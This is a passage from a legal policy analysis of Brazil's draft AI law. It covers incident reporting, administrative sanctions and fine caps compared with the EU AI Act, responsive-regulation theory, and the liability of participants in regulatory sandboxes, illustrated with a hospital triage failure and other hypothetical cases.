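Companies would have to report serious incidents within a "reasonable" time, which the authority would define. The data protection law takes the same approach to data breaches, but ANPD did not set a binding deadline of three working days until April 2024, more than three years after that law took effect. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, itself sets deadlines for high-risk systems: normally 15 days at most, 10 if someone has died, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

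When the authority receives a report, it assesses how serious the incident is and can order the company to reverse or reduce its effects. Article 31 does not require anyone to tell the victims.

Under a separate duty in article 24, paragraph 5, a provider or operator that learns of an unexpected risk to people's rights after a system is on the market or in service must immediately tell both the authority and the people affected. The two reporting deadlines are poorly matched, since a company must report a new risk at once but has a "reasonable" time to report an incident that has already endangered someone. Often the same event will trigger both duties, and the stricter deadline will then apply. But article 24 deals with impact assessments, which only high-risk systems need, so the provider of a lower-risk system could argue that paragraph 5 does not bind it.

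### A triage system that fails

Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank emergency patients by urgency. After an update, the program starts to rank older patients with heart attacks too low, as they often have no chest pain. On Monday an 80-year-old having a heart attack waits four hours and survives. On Wednesday the hospital finds nine similar errors and alerts the provider. On Friday the provider traces the fault to the update, which forty hospitals have installed.

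Monday's delay put a life at risk, so article 31 probably applies. But the hospital does not yet know whether the program or a nurse made the mistake, and the draft does not specify whether the deadline runs from the event, the first suspicion or the confirmed cause. With a limit of three working days, the hospital would have to report by Thursday if the deadline ran from the event, or by the following Wednesday if it ran from confirmation.

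By Friday at the latest, the provider knows of an unexpected risk and must warn the authority and the affected patients immediately. The regulation would have to define whether the affected patients are the ten whom the program ranked wrongly or everyone it has ranked since the update. The provider probably has no contact details for them, so the hospitals would have to send the warnings. The regulation would also have to settle whether the provider's report is enough or each hospital must file its own.

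The authority could then order the provider to withdraw the update, which would protect all forty hospitals at once. It could also order the first hospital to recheck its patients by hand. Anvisa, the federal health regulator, already receives reports of faulty medical devices, including software. Article 34 would require the authority and Anvisa to coordinate, but the hospital might still have to report the same failure twice. Under PL 6.237/2025, the relevant sector authority, presumably Anvisa in this case, would receive the records of relevant incidents.

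Reporting a serious incident with an AI triage program could expose a hospital to liability. Triage is a high-risk use, so a patient's claim would depend mainly on whether the program caused the harm, and the incident report could be the best evidence of that. The draft has no rule on whether patients can obtain these reports or use them in court. The hospital would therefore have a reason to attribute a delay in triage to staffing until someone proved otherwise.

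## Administrative sanctions and regulatory sandboxes

A hospital that concealed a failure of its triage program would risk a penalty from the authority as well as a lawsuit. Article 36 of the jurists' draft lists six sanctions for providers and operators that break the law:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the infraction, once the authority has confirmed it;
- exclusion from regulatory sandboxes, or limits on taking part in them, for up to five years;
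- suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, in part or in full, temporarily or permanently;
- a ban on processing certain databases.

Apart from a special rule for excessive-risk systems, the article does not specify which sanctions apply to which breaches, so in principle a company could be punished as severely for a missing log as for a discriminatory credit score. The database ban could stop a lender from using location data it had bought, but the draft has no rule on whether the lender must retire a model already trained on that data.

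### How large the fine can be

A private company's fine can reach 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes, with a cap of R$50 million per infraction. The maximum fine reaches this cap when that revenue is R$2.5 billion.

| Group's revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Highest fine per infraction | Highest fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| R$10 million | R$200,000 | R$200,000 | 2% |
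| R$500 million | R$10 million | R$10 million | 2% |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million | 2% |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | 0.5% |
| R$100 billion | R$2 billion | R$50 million | 0.05% |

The group in the last row takes in R$50 million in under five hours. At the other extreme, a foreign company that offers a free chatbot in Brazil and has no revenue there would face a maximum fine of zero, because the cap is 2% of revenue in Brazil.

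The maximum fine depends on what counts as one infraction, which the draft does not define. If a hiring program discriminates against 1,000 applicants, the authority could count one infraction or 1,000. Counting each applicant would raise the maximum for a large company from R$50 million to R$50 billion, which a court would be unlikely to accept.

Both figures match those in Brazil's data protection law of 2018. The jurists' commission did not adjust the R$50 million for inflation, which had reduced its value by about a fifth by the end of 2022. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for large companies. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. A group with worldwide turnover equivalent to R$100 billion could therefore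 face a fine of R$7 billion for a banned practice, 140 times the draft's maximum. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, which was public while the jurists were working, already allowed fines of up to 6%.

The fixed cap makes the fine a weak deterrent for the largest firms. A company that earns R$80 million from an unlawful system and receives the maximum fine of R$50 million for one infraction still keeps R$30 million. The authority must consider the offender's gain, but it cannot exceed the cap to remove that gain. Brazil's competition law handles this better because its fines for companies can reach 20% of revenue in the relevant line of business and cannot be lower than the gain, where the regulator can estimate it.

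Large companies would probably fear a suspension more than a fine. But suspending a bank's fraud-detection system, for example, would also expose the bank's customers to fraud, so the authority might hesitate. The draft has few sanctions between a fine that a large bank can easily afford and a suspension that hurts the people it is meant to protect. Compensation has no upper limit and could deter more than the fine, but only if enough victims sue and win.

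### How the authority would choose

The authority could impose a sanction only after a procedure that gave the company a full opportunity to defend itself. It could combine sanctions, but would have to apply them gradually and weigh twelve criteria. These include the gravity and nature of the breach, the degree of harm, the advantage gained or sought, and the offender's good faith, financial position and previous infractions. The authority would also consider whether the offender cooperated, corrected the problem promptly, had internal procedures for reducing risk, and followed a good-practice policy. The last two criteria are the sanction's proportionality to the breach and any other administrative penalties already final for the same act.

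Two lenders might use credit models that are equally biased against applicants from poor neighbourhoods. One discovers the bias in its own tests, tells the authority and fixes the model within a week. The other, which the authority has fined before, denies the problem for a year. A warning might be enough for the first lender, while the second would deserve a large fine and perhaps a suspension. The draft's criteria for setting sanctions support this result but do not guarantee it, because the draft gives them no weights.

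Article 37 lets the authority decide how much each factor counts in setting a penalty, but requires it to consult the public and publish its method in advance. Companies would know roughly what to expect, but enforcement could start late. The data protection law has a similar rule. Its sanctions became applicable in August 2021, but the data protection authority (ANPD) did not publish its method until February 2023. It imposed its first fine, of R$14,400, on a very small telemarketing company that July.

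Article 30 is the main provision that gives companies credit for good practice. It lets them write their own codes, alone or through associations, covering matters such as complaints, technical standards and internal supervision. The authority may review and approve these codes. A company can also adopt a governance programme, which must include plans for reversing harmful results and be updated through continuous monitoring. According to the Senado Federal, the commission wrote in its explanatory statement that it wanted to reward the good faith of companies that manage risks effectively.

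The draft gives companies credit too easily when the authority sets sanctions. Article 30 allows the authority to treat merely joining a code as a sign of good faith and requires it to consider membership when it sets a sanction. Other criteria are stricter and require procedures that the company has repeatedly and demonstrably used. Even these give credit for an algorithmic impact assessment, which the draft already makes compulsory for high-risk systems. A careful authority would give little weight to a code that a company signed and ignored.

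The authority can take preventive measures before its final decision if it has evidence, or a well-founded fear, that a company may cause harm that is irreparable or hard to repair, or may make the final decision ineffective. These measures include a coercive fine, which typically grows each day until the company obeys. The R$50 million limit also applies to this fine, so a fine of R$1 million a day would reach it after 50 days. A rich company could pay the full amount and keep using the system, unless the authority then ordered it to stop. The draft does not list the other preventive measures or limit how long they can last.

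### The compulsory minimum for excessive-risk systems

The authority has less discretion when a case involves an excessive-risk system. It must at least fine anyone who develops, supplies or uses one, and if the offender is a legal entity, it must also suspend the entity's activities. The suspension may be partial or total, and provisional or permanent.

A mandatory penalty heavier than a warning suits a company that knowingly sells a game designed to push children into dangerous stunts. It is harder to justify for a retailer that buys a shopping assistant without knowing that it uses subliminal techniques, and withdraws it the day the retailer finds out. The retailer may still have broken the law, because Article 14 covers dangerous effects as well as dangerous aims. Its good faith, cooperation and prompt correction would count in its favour, but the authority could not limit the sanction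 to a warning.

The rule can still be compatible with proportionality, because it sets no minimum fine and allows a partial, provisional suspension. The authority could impose a token fine and suspend only the shopping assistant for a few days. But the wording also allows it to shut down the retailer's whole business permanently. The rule refers to suspending the legal entity's *activities*, whereas article 36 elsewhere refers to suspending the *system*. Only the general requirement of proportionality prevents an extreme penalty.

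If a city government ran an unlawful social scoring scheme, the authority would have to suspend the city's activities, because a city government is a legal entity. A court would almost certainly limit the suspension to the scheme itself. The data protection law exempts public bodies from fines, but the draft does not, so taxpayers would also pay the city's fine.

### Penalties under other laws

None of these sanctions replaces the duty to compensate victims in full or the penalties under the Consumer Defence Code, the data protection law or other statutes. A bank that trained a credit model on personal data it had no right to use could owe compensation to the customers it harmed, a fine under the AI law and another under the data protection law. If the bank had more than R$2.5 billion in revenue, the two fines could total R$100 million.

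The draft softens this by requiring the authority to consider other administrative penalties, but only those that are already final. If two regulators investigate at the same time, neither has to take the other's likely fine into account.

Several senators wanted stricter limits on sanctions. Mecias de Jesus proposed letting only sector regulators impose them and barring double penalties. Senator Esperidião Amin, in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed that AI penalties not be added to those under data protection or consumer law for the same kind of conduct. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records that the Senate's AI committee rejected Jesus's amendment and similar ones on 5 December 2024. The Senate text still allows penalties under the different laws to accumulate, so Amin's rule was not adopted either.

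Accumulating sanctions is defensible because misusing personal data and failing to test a model for bias are different wrongs, even when one product involves both. The senators' objection is stronger when two regulators punish exactly the same act. Requiring the second regulator to deduct the first fine from its own would have answered that objection without giving companies immunity under either law.

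The Senate changed the sanctions much less than the liability rules. Article 50 of its text still has six sanctions, from a warning to a ban on processing databases. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a guide from an AI compliance vendor, gives the same ceilings of R$50 million and 2% of revenue. One change does reduce the pressure on companies. CGI.br points out that they can earn more lenient treatment under article 50 by carrying out the preliminary risk assessment, which the Senate made optional.

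### A test against responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation is that a regulator should begin with advice and persuasion, escalate to fines and suspensions if a company refuses to cooperate, and ease off when it complies. This is usually pictured as a pyramid, with the mild measures that settle most cases at the base and rarely used severe ones at the top. The theory grew partly out of research on coal-mining accidents, which found that persuasion worked best when inspectors could also punish.

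In *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, published in a University of Brasília journal, Dalmoro (2025) asked whether the Senate had moved the bill closer to responsive regulation. He compared four texts: the bill as filed in May 2023, the committee report of June 2024, the committee's final version and the text that the full Senate passed. He selected 137 terms, such as "cooperation", "good faith" and "sanction", and used software to measure how often they occurred and which ones appeared together. He concluded that the filed bill had only marginal responsive elements and that the senators then moved it further from the model. The text grew from 45 articles to 80, and he argued that its more detailed rules would leave regulators less room to adjust their response to each company.

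The word counts do not support the second half of that conclusion. Dalmoro reports that responsive vocabulary was slightly more prominent in the committee's final version than in the filed bill. He relies instead on the extra detail, but length is a poor measure of rigidity because many of the new articles deal with new subjects. Article 36 already had six sanctions, with the same first and last items, although he describes the Senate's six as fuller than the original ones. The filed bill also already provided for sandboxes, which he presents as one of the authority's new roles.

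His finding about the starting point should apply to the jurists' draft, because Pacheco barely altered these articles when he filed it. But "marginal" understates their importance. A term that occurs once in a list of sentencing criteria can change the outcome of every case, and the draft makes cooperation, repeat offending and prompt correction relevant to every penalty. The authority could also settle cases by agreement. The commission chose this approach deliberately, having put responsive regulation in the title of one of its hearing panels.

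The draft still falls short of an enforcement pyramid, because it does not clearly require the authority to try a lighter sanction first. The data protection law comes closer, since ANPD can suspend a database or ban data processing only after imposing a lesser sanction, such as a fine, in the same case. The draft's compulsory minimum does the opposite by ruling out a warning, however cooperative the offender is. For most systems, the draft arguably lets the authority choose whether to practise responsive regulation.

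### Sandboxes and who can open them

Brazil's 2021 law on startups already allowed sector regulators to run sandboxes, in which companies get temporary permission to test innovative products under simplified conditions, as Advocacia-Geral da União's *Guia Referencial de Sandbox Regulatório* (2024) explains. The jurists' 2022 draft would add a sandbox specifically for AI, which the competent authority could authorise at a company's request (article 38). Sector regulators could still run their own sandboxes, but would have to notify the authority of any that involved AI. The authority could comment on these trials but not veto them (article 34, paragraph 2).

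Under article 39, an application must describe an innovative use of technology and the improvements it offers, such as lower costs, greater safety or benefits to consumers. It must also include a "discontinuity plan", which covers how the project will remain viable once the authorisation ends. The plan does not have to cover what would happen to people who had come to depend on the service. The draft does not expressly require applicants to estimate the risks to bystanders, obtain their consent or take out insurance. The authority could add such conditions by regulation, and could limit or halt a trial to protect fundamental rights, consumers or personal data (article 40).

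The draft's most important omission is that it does not specify which duties the AI authority could lift for sandbox participants. The startups law lets regulators set aside their own rules during a trial, and the AI authority could presumably relax its own regulations too. It probably could not waive duties that Congress had written into the law, such as the impact assessment for high-risk systems, and it certainly could not waive the bans in article 14. A company might therefore go through a demanding application for modest relief.

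### Why participants remain liable

Article 41 keeps sandbox participants liable under the ordinary rules for any harm their experiments cause to third parties. If a startup's driverless delivery vehicle breaks a cyclist's leg during a sandbox test, the startup is strictly liable, as it would be outside the sandbox, and the authority's permission is no defence.

The argument for relief from liability is that experiments benefit others besides the company running them. The regulator learns which rules work, competitors learn from failures, and the public may get safer products. A startup that must pay for every accident bears the whole cost of producing these shared benefits, and may decide not to test or to test in another country. Strict liability during trials could also favour the companies already dominating the market, because a large company can absorb a claim that would bankrupt a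 small one.

These are good reasons to share the cost, but they do not justify leaving it with the cyclist, who never agreed to take part and gains no more from the experiment than anyone else. If the public benefits, it could help pay, for example by subsidising insurance. Liability also gives the startup a reason to slow the vehicle down near cyclists, which matters most while nobody knows how it will behave. The weakness of article 41 is that a right to compensation is worth little against a company with no assets. Compulsory insurance, which the commission's own liability panel favoured, would have protected both the cyclist and the startup.

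Relief from fines is easier to defend, because it takes nothing away from victims. The EU's AI Act keeps sandbox participants liable for harm but spares them administrative fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. The jurists' draft contains no such exemption. A startup that discovered a breach during a trial and reported it could only hope that the authority would credit its cooperation.

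The Senate text keeps the rule on liability in sandboxes but provides more of its help for small companies outside them. Its article 67 requires regulators to set different criteria for systems from small businesses and startups that promote the national technology industry, and article 73 provides for simplified regimes for some research and public-interest projects, according to CGI.br. The jurists' draft only allowed the authority to treat small companies differently. The Senate's approach could help many more firms than a sandbox, which can handle only a few trials at a time, but these firms would operate on the open market without the close supervision that makes lighter rules safer in a trial.
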